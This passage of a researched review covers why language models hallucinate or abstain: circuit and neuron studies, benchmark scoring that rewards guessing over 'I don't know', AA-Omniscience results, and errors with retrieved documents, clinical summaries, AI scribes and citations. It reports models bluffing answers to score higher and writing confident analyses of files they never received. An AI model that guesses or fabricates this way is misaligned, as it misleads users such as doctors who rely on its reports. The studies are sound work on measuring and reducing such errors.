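To find the components responsible, Nguyen and colleagues gave every attention head and feed-forward block a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplied its output. They adjusted the gates to raise Δ(x) on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while also pushing every gate to open in one run and to close in another. Most gates moved in the direction they were pushed. They called a component commitment-promoting if its gate stayed open despite the push to close, and abstention-promoting if its gate stayed closed despite the push to open. Together these components form the commit-abstain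 circuit, which contained a median of 5.2% of each model's components.

The components that promoted committing to an answer tended to sit in earlier layers. On unanswerable questions, the margin in favor of answering grew over roughly the first 80% of the layers, whether the model eventually answered or declined. The margin then dropped sharply when the model declined, but this correction was too weak or came too late when the model gave an unsupported answer.

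This finding is compatible with the default refusal in Claude. A refusal could be the default, meaning that its features are active when nothing suppresses them, and still take effect in the last layers. However, the two findings come from different models, and nobody has shown that they involve the same mechanism.

The label "commitment-promoting" is also a little misleading. It implies that removing those components would make a model decline more, but removing them caused many more switches from declining to answering (31.7%) than the reverse (3.4%). The gates select components that contribute differently to answerable and unanswerable questions, so removing those components mostly damaged the model's ability to separate the two kinds of question.

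Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small classifier on the circuit's outputs to decide when a model should abstain. It was right on 81.4% of questions, 12.2 percentage points better than using the sign of Δ(x). A classifier that used the same number of components from outside the circuit averaged about 69%, no better than Δ(x), which is good evidence that the circuit matters. But HaMI, an existing detector that uses whole hidden states, reached about 79% without locating any circuit.

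Most of the 12.2-point gain in accuracy came from declining fewer answerable questions. The models had wrongly declined 32% of these, and the classifier cut this to 12.7%. The accuracy figures are consistent with a test split evenly between answerable and unanswerable questions. If so, the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered fell only from about 30% to 25%. On two benchmarks the classifier had not been trained on, accuracy rose by an average of 6.9 points.

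Changing a model's first word does not necessarily change what follows. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, pushed the hidden state of Qwen3-1.7B towards refusal on questions the model had answered wrongly. Most replies then opened like refusals, typically with "As", but only about a third went on to decline, and the rest still gave an answer. Forcing the opening word without changing the hidden state led to refusals equally often. Pushing the hidden state the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers and left correct answers intact, so it seems to have affected whether the model tried to answer, not the facts it had stored.

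### Hallucination neurons

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the bolder claim that a tiny set of neurons is associated with hallucination in general. The researchers had a model answer questions from the trivia benchmark TriviaQA ten times each, then kept 1,000 questions that it got right every time and 1,000 that it got wrong every time. They measured each neuron's contribution while the model was writing the answer, and trained a classifier to predict errors from as few neurons as possible. The classifier selected less than 0.1% of the model's neurons.

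The table shows the classifier's accuracy on new trivia answers and on questions about things that do not exist, such as a medicine with a made-up name. For comparison, Gao and colleagues also trained classifiers on the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Model | Trivia, random neurons | Trivia, selected neurons | Made-up things, random neurons | Made-up things, selected neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
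| Mistral 7B | 61.7% | 78.4% | 80.9% | 91.1% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 61.1% | 81.0% | 57.4% | 86.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.0% | 76.9% | 56.9% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65.2% | 83.6% | 58.2% | 95.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.1% | 70.1% | 50.6% | 43.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.4% | 82.7% | 69.6% | 96.7% |

The selected neurons predicted errors better in every test except the one on made-up things in Llama 3.1 8B. They also predicted errors in the corresponding base models, so they seem to form during pretraining. When Gao and colleagues amplified them, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises, adopt misleading context, give in to a user's mistaken objection and follow harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues call this over-compliance and suggest that hallucination is one form of it.

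Two later studies support the idea that such neurons can help detect errors but cast doubt on other parts of the claim. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained classifiers in six domains, including trivia, law, finance and computer code, on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The classifiers averaged an AUROC of 0.783 in the domain they were trained on but only 0.563 in other domains. Switching the neurons off or tripling their activity changed the rate of wrong answers by less than one percentage point.

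Their test covers more than hallucination in the usual sense, because it counts any wrong answer. Misjudging the sentiment of a financial headline or missing a security flaw in code is an error, but not obviously the same failure as inventing a fact. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, compared three sets of factual questions and found that the classifiers did transfer between them. One trained on trivia scored 0.868 on biomedical questions. How much the tasks differ may therefore explain most of the disagreement over transfer.

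Cavus and colleagues argue that the selected neurons are not unique, which is a more basic problem. When neurons rise and fall together, a classifier that must use few of them will pick one and leave out the others, much as a person needs only one of several thermometers in the same room. In Gemma 3 4B, 19 of the 22 selected neurons were strongly correlated with unselected neurons, and no neuron was selected for all three question sets.

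The result of their intervention also fits poorly with the idea that these neurons produce hallucinations. Switching them off in Gemma 3 4B lowered trivia accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, although removing a cause of false answers should have raised it. Cavus and colleagues treat the statistically significant change as support for a causal role, but a small loss of accuracy could equally mean that the neurons do something useful. The evidence better supports a signal spread over many neurons, a few of which are enough to detect hallucination, than a small set of neurons that causes it.

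### Questions that are easy to fill in

Whether a model invents an answer also depends on what the question asks for. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models about made-up people, companies, places and other things, so the only right response was to decline. They asked 200 questions about each of 15 relations, such as the country of a landmark or the chief executive of a company.

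A relation is linear to the extent that a single formula leads from the subject to the answer inside the network:

ô = Ws + b

Here s is the network's representation of the subject, such as a landmark, and ô is the predicted representation of the answer, such as its country. W and b stay the same for every subject. Lu and colleagues fitted them on real examples, then used other real examples to measure how much closer ô was to the right answer than s was.

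The more linear the relation, the more often the models invented an answer, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84. The correlation also held in a model with 123 billion parameters, at 0.58. The country of a landmark is highly linear, and one model placed the fictional Tedoso Hall in the United States. Lu and colleagues suggest that a formula that works for all landmarks still produces a country when the landmark does not exist. No comparable formula produces the name of a company's chief executive, so the network is less able to produce an answer when it lacks the fact.

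Another explanation is that some answers are easier to guess regardless of linearity, because there are few countries and constellations but countless possible chief executives. Lu and colleagues found that linearity still helped to predict invention after accounting for how concentrated the possible answers were, but they could not fully separate the two effects. They also did not intervene on the formula, so the result remains a correlation across 15 relations. But when the models did answer questions about real subjects, they were more accurate on the more linear relations.

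### What a classifier reads in the hidden state

Many of these studies train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a model's refusals or errors from its hidden state. The hidden state also contains the question, so a successful probe does not show that the network represents its own ignorance. In Kazei's tests, all 147 of Qwen3-1.7B's refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended. Nearly all such questions named a year, so a probe could do well by detecting the year.

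Kazei therefore compared each probe with classifiers that saw only features of the question, such as its words and subject area. The hidden state added 7.4 percentage points of accuracy in Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 in Gemma 2 2B for predicting whether the model would refuse rather than answer wrongly. It added at most 3 points for predicting whether Qwen's answer would be correct, which is within the noise. In Llama 3.2 3B, however, it added 21 to 25 points on two other benchmarks. Kazei notes that Meta had trained Llama 3 models to decline questions they answered confidently but wrongly, a step the reports on the other two models do not describe.

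Researchers can also get much of what a probe finds from the model's output. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that ten simple properties of the visible answer predicted errors at least as well as hidden-state probes did. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found that hidden states added information in Qwen and Llama models, but the gain in AUROC over output-based signals was only 0.002 to 0.060. A signal that researchers can decode is not necessarily a belief, or even something the network uses. Whether any such signal amounts to knowledge is a separate philosophical question.

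Interventions give stronger evidence than probes, but they require access to a model's internal numbers, which companies rarely grant to outsiders. Most of this research therefore uses open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The main exception is Claude 3.5 Haiku, which dates from 2024. Much larger models with different post-training may decline or answer through other mechanisms.

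## Why models are rewarded for guessing, and how often they guess wrongly

Developers could train a model to abstain whenever its answer would probably be wrong. But most of the tests they use to compare models give "I don't know" the same mark as a wrong answer, so a model that guesses tends to outscore an equally knowledgeable one that abstains. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why hallucinations persist after post-training.

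### Why a guess beats a blank

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average, so it is better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. For example, guessing someone's birthday at random earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

The effect on a ranking can be large. Suppose two models can each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly without guessing. One abstains on the other 30, while the second guesses and gets 6 of them right. The model that guesses ranks higher, with 76 points to 70, even though it makes 24 false statements and the other makes none.

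In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues checked how ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards treat abstention. Nine gave no credit for it, including SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that does not help solve the problem gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with some factual errors gets 5 or 6. "I don't know" could therefore still score lower than a hallucination. Language models used as graders also sometimes mark long wrong answers as right, even in mathematics, which further rewards bluffing.

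### How large the penalty should be

A test can discourage guessing by taking away L points for a wrong answer. Answering then earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set L/(1 + L) equal to t and solve for the penalty:

L = t/(1 − t)

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right gains an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, and one with a 60% chance loses an average of 0.6. At 75%, answering and not answering give the same average score. Thresholds of 50% and 90% need penalties of 1 and 9. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.) In the example of the two models, a penalty of 3 would cut the guesser's score from 76 to 4 and leave the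 other model's at 70.

Giving partial credit for abstaining has the same effect as penalizing wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns 0, subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3.

Some exams have long penalized wrong answers, including India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric, so that a model can adjust to it. No single penalty suits every use, because a wrong guess at an acronym usually matters much less than a wrong guess at an elevator's capacity limit. Kalai and colleagues also propose adding penalties to the mainstream benchmarks, since a few separate hallucination tests would have little influence while many other tests reward guessing.

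### What post-training does to calibration

Pretraining and rewards for right answers favor different probabilities. Suppose the evidence in the training text gives a 40% chance that someone was born in June, a 35% chance for March and 2.5% for each other month. The pretraining penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match these figures. A model that samples its answer from those probabilities is right about 29% of the time. If post-training instead gives 1 point for a right answer, the model scores best by saying "June" every time, which is right 40% of the time.

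Training with this reward therefore pushes the probability of "June" towards 100%, although its chance of being right stays at 40%. The model becomes more accurate but less calibrated. The shift is rarely complete, because developers usually limit how far post-training can move a model from its starting point. The shift is consistent with the loss of calibration that OpenAI measured in GPT-4.

The effect of human ratings depends on what the raters can judge. In the usual method, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model is trained to give answers with higher predicted ratings. Kalai and colleagues report that such methods have reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, which raters can often recognise. But a rater who cannot check an obscure date may prefer a definite date to an admission of ignorance. Hu and colleagues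 say the overall effect on hallucination is still debated. According to Kalai and colleagues, a 2024 experiment by Gekhman, Yona and others found that teaching a model new facts by training it on example answers could reduce hallucination at first and increase it later.

Behavioral calibration, as Kalai and colleagues call it, matters more to users than calibrated token probabilities. A model is behaviorally calibrated if, for any confidence threshold stated in the prompt, it answers when its answer is at least that likely to be right and abstains otherwise. An outsider can test this without access to the model's probabilities by changing the threshold and counting right and wrong answers.

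### Rewarding abstention and honest confidence

The same penalties can be used in training rewards. With a penalty of 3, a model that says "June" with a 40% chance of being right would score −1.4 points on average (0.4 − 0.6 × 3), so training would favor "I don't know". Hu and colleagues note several recently proposed rewards that penalize hallucination or favor truthful answers.

A reward can also encourage a model to state its confidence. One standard penalty, the Brier score, is the squared gap between the stated confidence q and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². This is smallest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right.

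With the Brier score alone, a model could avoid any penalty by always giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. Adding 1 point for a right answer solves this. If the model reports q honestly, the average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which is higher for answers more likely to be right. The model should then say "June" and add that it is 40% confident. Kalai and colleagues cite *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and others, 2025), which trains models to reason about their uncertainty using this kind of reward.

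A developer can also reduce hallucination without further training. In the 2026 version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues tried a consistency check on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first one, and otherwise it abstained. The shares of wrong answers in the table are calculated by subtracting the score with a penalty of 1 from accuracy.

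| Model | Right without check | Right with check | Wrong without check | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check cut wrong answers by a third to two thirds but lowered every model's accuracy. A developer who cared mainly about an accuracy leaderboard would reject it. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the check raised all four models' scores, and GPT-5's rose from 5 to 28 out of 100.

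Kalai and colleagues then stated the scoring rule in each question. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, and the check improved their scores at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is less impressive because the instructions there ruled out abstaining, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining when they disagreed.

Stating the penalty did not make the models cautious enough, either. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. With a penalty of 3, a model breaks even when 75% of the answers it gives are right, and all four fell below that.

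Ranking models by accuracy can also put them in the wrong order. When the questions did not mention scoring, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini, a later small OpenAI model, got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. When both models were told always to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so o4-mini's earlier lead had come from guessing. Abstaining had also been sensible, because when GPT-5-mini answered about 62 more questions in every 100, it gained only about 6 right answers and added about 56 wrong ones.

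### Is scoring the main cause?

Kalai and colleagues claim that benchmark scoring explains why hallucinations persist. They reason that developers choose data, network designs and training methods partly by benchmark scores, so a scoring rule that favors guessing affects the model at many points, even if nobody trains on the benchmark itself. Scoring cannot explain how hallucinations begin, since base models produce them before anyone grades their answers.

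That is plausible, but their experiment does not test it directly. The experiment changed the prompts and scoring for models that were already trained. A direct test would train copies of one model under different scoring rules and compare how often they hallucinate.

Benchmarks seem to leave developers a lot of freedom. OpenAI released both of its small models while most public benchmarks still gave no credit for abstaining, but one declined 63% of the questions and the other 3%. Developers also measure false statements separately. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the company's tests of the model, uses a "net score" that adds 1 point for a right answer and subtracts 1 for a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues cite this card and OpenAI's card for GPT-5 as evidence that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models. If rates fell while the main leaderboards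 still rewarded guessing, that reward cannot be decisive, though it may have slowed the improvement.

The negative scores under stated penalties could count for or against the theory. They show that stating a better scoring rule does not by itself make a model cautious. But these models' earlier training had probably rewarded only right answers, so it is not surprising that a sentence in the prompt did not undo its effects.

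Errors that a model makes with high confidence are a more serious difficulty. On a small model, uncertainty-based detectors could hardly tell wrong answers to Hu and colleagues' scientist questions from right ones. If a model's internal signals give a false answer a 95% chance of being right, even a penalty of 9 for wrong answers gives it no reason to abstain. Repeated penalties in training could teach it to distrust those signals, but the scoring rule alone does not provide the information they lack. Scoring is therefore a weak explanation for confident mistakes, though it convincingly explains guesses that a model could have recognised as guesses.

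It is not obvious which scoring rule would be best. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they question a chatbot, so a test without one is closer to ordinary use. Sorting replies into right, wrong and abstaining also leaves out useful answers such as "I would guess June".

### How AA-Omniscience counts wrong answers

One widely used test, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), already penalises wrong answers. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The models cannot search the web, and they are told in the prompt that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

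Another language model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coke made from bituminous coal, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that says the model is not certain of the value counts as not attempted.

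If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, the three main measures are:

accuracy = c/(c + p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

The net score, which Jackson and colleagues originally called the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. Its penalty of 1 for a wrong answer makes answering worthwhile when the model is more than 50% confident. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of the model's answers are false.

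This makes the rate easy to misread. Suppose a model gets 40 questions right, gets 30 wrong and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is 50%. If it learns the answers to 20 of the questions it declined, it will get 60 right, get 30 wrong and decline 10. Its rate will rise to 75%, although it makes no more false statements than before.

None of these figures is an error rate for everyday use. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and Jackson and colleagues tested them on models from many companies to make sure they were hard enough. They acknowledge that this method may favor or disadvantage models related to GPT-5, and that the questions are all in English and draw heavily on English-speaking countries.

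### From 2025 to the current models

At the launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. The best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. It answered 36% of the questions correctly and about 31% wrongly. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, answered 39% correctly, but its hallucination rate was 81%, so it answered about 49% of all the questions wrongly. Despite the instruction in the prompt, every model but one attempted at least 65% of the questions. Larger open models tended to have higher accuracy, but not consistently lower hallucination rates.

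By September 2026, the best models knew far more. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions and got 67.2% right, the highest accuracy it had measured until then. The hallucination rate was 72.6%, which means about 24 wrong answers per 100 questions and a net score of about 43. Compared with Claude 4.1 Opus, right answers had nearly doubled and wrong answers had fallen by about a quarter. The hallucination rate still rose from about 49%, because there were far fewer questions that the model did not get right. Most of the improvement came from greater knowledge rather than greater willingness to abstain.

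When a model attempts more questions, the extra errors can also cancel out a gain in knowledge. Fable 5.1 was more accurate than its predecessor, Fable 5, but it made about 2 more errors per 100 questions, so their net scores were level.

Scores from version 1.1 of the test, released in October 2026, are not directly comparable with earlier ones. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) explains that the new version removed questions that had become too easy to distinguish between models, and that most models score lower as a result. The company publishes some of the questions and keeps the others private. The 86 models tested at launch did almost equally well on both sets, so there is little sign that the published questions have inflated the scores.

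Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the new version with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, which means it gets about 12 questions in 100 wrong. Those 12 are about 57% of the 21 it does not get right, which is its hallucination rate, but only about 13% of its right and wrong answers combined. Another model may have answered some of the questions. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 in June, a fallback mechanism could send questions that triggered a safety filter to another Anthropic model, and the entry for Fable 5.2 also carries a "fallback" label.

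Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. This doesn't show that it knows much, because a model can reach a low rate by declining to answer nearly everything it is unsure of. Even LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. But Gemini's 4% rate does mean that it makes false statements on fewer than 4 in every 100 questions, compared with 12 for Fable.

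Gemini's accuracy must also be well below Fable's. The three highest net scores all belong to versions of Fable 5.2, and the third is 64. With its hallucination rate of 4%, Gemini would have scored higher than 64 if its accuracy had been above about 66%.

Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose Gemini 4 Carbon gets 60% of the questions right, which would mean 1.6 wrong answers in 100. Fable would lead by 67 to about 58 with a penalty of 1, but Gemini would lead by about 55 to 43 with a penalty of 3. They would tie at a penalty of about 1.8, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 65%. This comparison assumes both models' answers stay the same, though either might abstain more if the prompt stated a higher penalty.

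Leaderboard scoring has changed somewhat since Kalai and colleagues made their argument. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists AA-Omniscience among the nine tests that make up the company's main ranking, so wrong answers now lower a model's score there. The penalty is small enough for other strengths to outweigh it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that Claude Opus 5 took first place in that ranking even though its hallucination rate had risen to 50% because it answered more often when uncertain.

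## Errors when the model is given documents, recordings or search results

Many products give the model material before it answers, such as web pages, a company's files or a patient's notes. When a program picks that material from a larger collection, the method is called retrieval. This material can supply facts that the model never learned and correct associations that would otherwise cause errors. Hu and colleagues nearly eliminated the errors on their scientist questions by putting both profiles in the prompt.

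In that test, however, the right text was always present, short and complete. In ordinary use, a program first has to find the right text and fit it into the prompt. The model then has to use it correctly and cite it, and errors can occur at every step.

### One question, five errors

Suppose a doctor asks a hospital's records system which blood thinner a patient takes. A note from 2021 says the patient started warfarin. A note from this March reads "Stop warfarin. Start apixaban 2.5 mg twice daily." The right answer is apixaban 2.5 mg, with a link to the March note.

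| Step | What goes wrong | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a source | The search returns only the 2021 note | Warfarin |
| Reading it | The program cuts off the March note after its first sentence | No blood thinner |
| Combining it with training | The model writes the more usual dose instead of the one in the note | Apixaban 5 mg |
| Writing the claim | The model adds a reason that the note does not give | Apixaban 2.5 mg, because warfarin caused bleeding |
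| Attaching the citation | The model links to the wrong note | Apixaban 2.5 mg, citing the 2021 note |

"Warfarin" and "no blood thinner" are both consistent with the text the model received, so a checker given only that text will find no error in either answer. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad et al., 2026), a test of answers with citations, therefore treats retrieval errors as a separate failure from hallucination. The patient is at risk either way. The answer with the wrong link is true, but a doctor who follows the link will read that the patient takes warfarin.

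### Notes left out of the prompt

A long hospital record may not fit into a prompt, so the software may include only part of it. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes a tool at UC San Diego Health that used the original GPT-4 from March 2023. The notes and the finished summary together could take up at most 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 English words. The tool drew on hospital discharge summaries, emergency physicians' notes and outpatient physicians' notes, so it missed any change of drug that appeared only in a pharmacist's note.

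Newer models accept much longer prompts, but tools still leave out most of a patient's record. In August 2026, Bodanki, Capone and others posted a medRxiv preprint on Epic IP Insights, a generative AI tool built into the records software of a seven-hospital system. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the tool wrote 706 summaries of 445 hospital encounters and used on average only 5.8% of the available notes.

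The figure shows how much depends on which notes the tool selects. If the March note is among the other 94%, no improvement in the model will produce the right answer. But the figure is not an omission rate, because hospital notes repeat one another a great deal, and a skipped note matters only if it contains something that belonged in the summary.

The researchers measured false statements with an automated detector that split each summary into small factual units. They developed it on 30 summaries and compared it with physicians' judgments on another five, where it agreed with the physicians on 96.95% of 295 units. In the remaining 671 summaries, the detector flagged 11.79% of 40,452 units as hallucinated, or about seven per summary. If the detector is wrong as often as it was in the comparison, and always in the same direction, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 15%. Five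 summaries is also a small sample for validating a detector.

The tool was also inconsistent. The researchers compared 385 pairs of summaries, each pair generated from the same record, and only 37.9% of the pairs matched in meaning. This does not give an error rate, because some of the mismatched pairs may have been accurate summaries that selected different details from a long record. But two doctors could still learn different things about the same patient.

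Other studies of clinical writing have found much lower rates. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation by Asgari and others in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences from model-written notes. They found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%, and judged that 44% of the hallucinations could affect diagnosis or treatment. The tasks and checking methods differ, so neither result disproves the other.

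Doctors seem to find such drafts useful but incomplete. *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (epocrates, 2026) describes a trial in which physicians used the model's text in 57% of 384 discharges, and the main concern was missing details. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* (Becker's Hospital Review) describes a less favorable pilot on 100 admissions at NYU Langone Health. Junior doctors edited the AI drafts less than physician-written ones, but senior doctors found more errors in the AI drafts.

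### Files and images that never arrive

Sometimes the model receives none of the material the user meant to provide. An upload can fail, a scanned PDF may contain only a picture of its text, and a link may lead to a login page. If the software does not report the failure, the model has only the user's question and perhaps a filename such as "Q3 sales report", which is enough for it to write what a sales report usually contains.

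OpenAI measured this by deleting the images from prompts that asked about them. Its o3 model still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. Both figures appear in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (2026), an essay that Pascal Hetzscholdt published and credited to the AI model Claude. They apply only to prompts with a missing image, so they don't measure how often uploads fail. The large drop from o3 to GPT-5 suggests that developers can mostly train models not to answer without the image.

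It would also help if software reported what it actually read, as Hetzscholdt proposes in an essay. A message that the model received 0 of 60 pages of a contract would alert users before they relied on the summary. Without that message, someone would have to read the contract to discover that the model had made up a fluent summary.

### Recordings

AI scribes turn a recorded consultation into a medical note. Typically, speech recognition produces a transcript and a language model writes the note from it. If the transcript names the wrong drug, a note that follows it faithfully will be wrong too, and a reader can catch the mistake only by checking the note against the recording or someone's memory of the conversation.

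The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province chose AI scribes for its doctors. Evaluators had tested each system on two simulated conversations. Of the 20 approved systems, 12 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one conversation, and nine fabricated information. The auditor's summary says that "most" of the approved systems had inaccuracies, while Ars Technica's *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) says that all 20 had some problem.

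The failures were common to most of the products on the market, though two conversations are too few to estimate how often a scribe makes mistakes in a clinic. Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible, replied that the errors had come up in testing and that doctors make the final decisions on prescriptions (CP24, 2026). His first point is less reassuring because the province did not require vendors to fix the errors before it approved them.

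### When a document and the training disagree

In the blood thinner example, the model replaced the dose in the note with a more familiar one. This kind of error seems uncommon when the text that determines the answer is short and clear, as it was in Hu and colleagues' test.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and accept a document that is wrong. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, found that language models can treat confident medical language as true even when it is clearly false. Eyal Klang, who heads generative AI there, told HIT Consultant (2026) that these models respond more to how a claim is written than to whether it is correct. If the March note said 25 mg by mistake, a model might copy the figure, although no normal dose is that high.

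Always trusting the document over training, or training over the document, can't prevent both errors. The note is the better guide to which drug this patient takes, since the training text almost certainly doesn't mention the patient, but the model should rely more on its training to judge whether 25 mg is a believable dose. A good answer would report the drug and dose in the note and point out that the dose looks wrong.

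### Real sources that do not support the claim

HalluHard tests whether the sources a model cites support its claims. It contains 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model adds two follow-up questions to each conversation, and the prompts require the model under test to cite its sources. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues ran 100 conversations in each subject except programming and checked up to five claims from every reply.

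A program built on GPT-5-mini searches for the cited source, fetches the full text, including PDFs, and checks whether the reference is correct and whether its content supports the claim. The claim counts as a hallucination if either check fails. In one example, a model cited the real paper on SimpleQA for the claim that the benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge". Checking only that the paper exists would have missed this error, because the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

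For programming, the checker flags a whole reply if it contains an invented package, import or function. The table gives the percentage of replies that failed for programming and the percentage of claims that failed for everything else.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
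| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search clearly helped both models overall. With search, failure rates rose by 2 to 3 points for GPT-5.2 in law and for Opus in programming, but differences that small could be chance. Both models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

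The results for research papers show which errors search removes. Subtracting the claims with a wrong reference from all the failed claims leaves those that cite a correct reference but go beyond what it says:

| Research papers | Wrong or invented reference | Correct reference, unsupported claim | Supported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |
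| GPT-5.2 thinking, no search | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |

Search removed about four fifths of the bad references. But GPT-5.2 still cited real sources for claims they didn't support almost as often as it did without search. Fan and colleagues note that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. A model can therefore cite a paper after seeing little more than its title and a short extract. Opus cited encyclopedic pages more often and GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, so part of Opus's advantage may come from choosing sources that were easier to read.

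On about 120 claims from the research questions, the checker matched the consensus of two human annotators 97.0% of the time on references and 87.9% on content. Differences of a few points in the tables therefore mean little, but checking errors could hardly explain Opus's fall from 84.0% to 29.6%.

Mistakes also carried over within a conversation. In the subjects with citations, failure rates rose in later replies, and 3% to 20% of the wrong references in a first reply reappeared later. The model receives its own earlier answers as part of the prompt, so it can draw on an invented reference as it would on any other document. In programming, failure rates fell in later replies, probably because the follow-up questions became narrower.

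More reasoning did not consistently reduce errors. On the legal questions without search, GPT-5.2 failed on 46.4% of claims with reasoning off and 25.7% at the highest setting, but it did worse at the medium setting than at the low one. Opus stayed at about 45% across settings. Longer reasoning tended to produce more detailed replies with more references, which gave the models more chances to be wrong.

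Legal research tools also hallucinate, even when they search collections of legal documents before answering. Magesh and colleagues tested commercial tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in 2024, and each hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of questions. GPT-4 without such a collection hallucinated more often. Most of HalluHard's legal questions come from this study, but the two sets of results cannot be compared to measure progress, because Magesh and colleagues graded whole answers and HalluHard grades single claims. A real case cited for something the court never held is harder to catch than an invented case, although invented cases in court filings get more attention.

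### Which questions search can settle

Search works very well when the answer is a short fact that many pages state. GPT-5 with reasoning and web search gets 95.1% on SimpleQA. This is close to the maximum, because about 3% of the benchmark's own answers are thought to be wrong. Longer answers on well-documented topics are also mostly accurate. OpenAI tested five of its 2025 models with browsing on two benchmarks of such answers, LongFact and FActScore, and found hallucination rates between 0.6% and 5.7%.

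HalluHard's rates are many times higher because its questions require details that may appear only deep inside one document. The same model could be used in a product advertised as having a 1% hallucination rate and in one that fails on 30% of claims.

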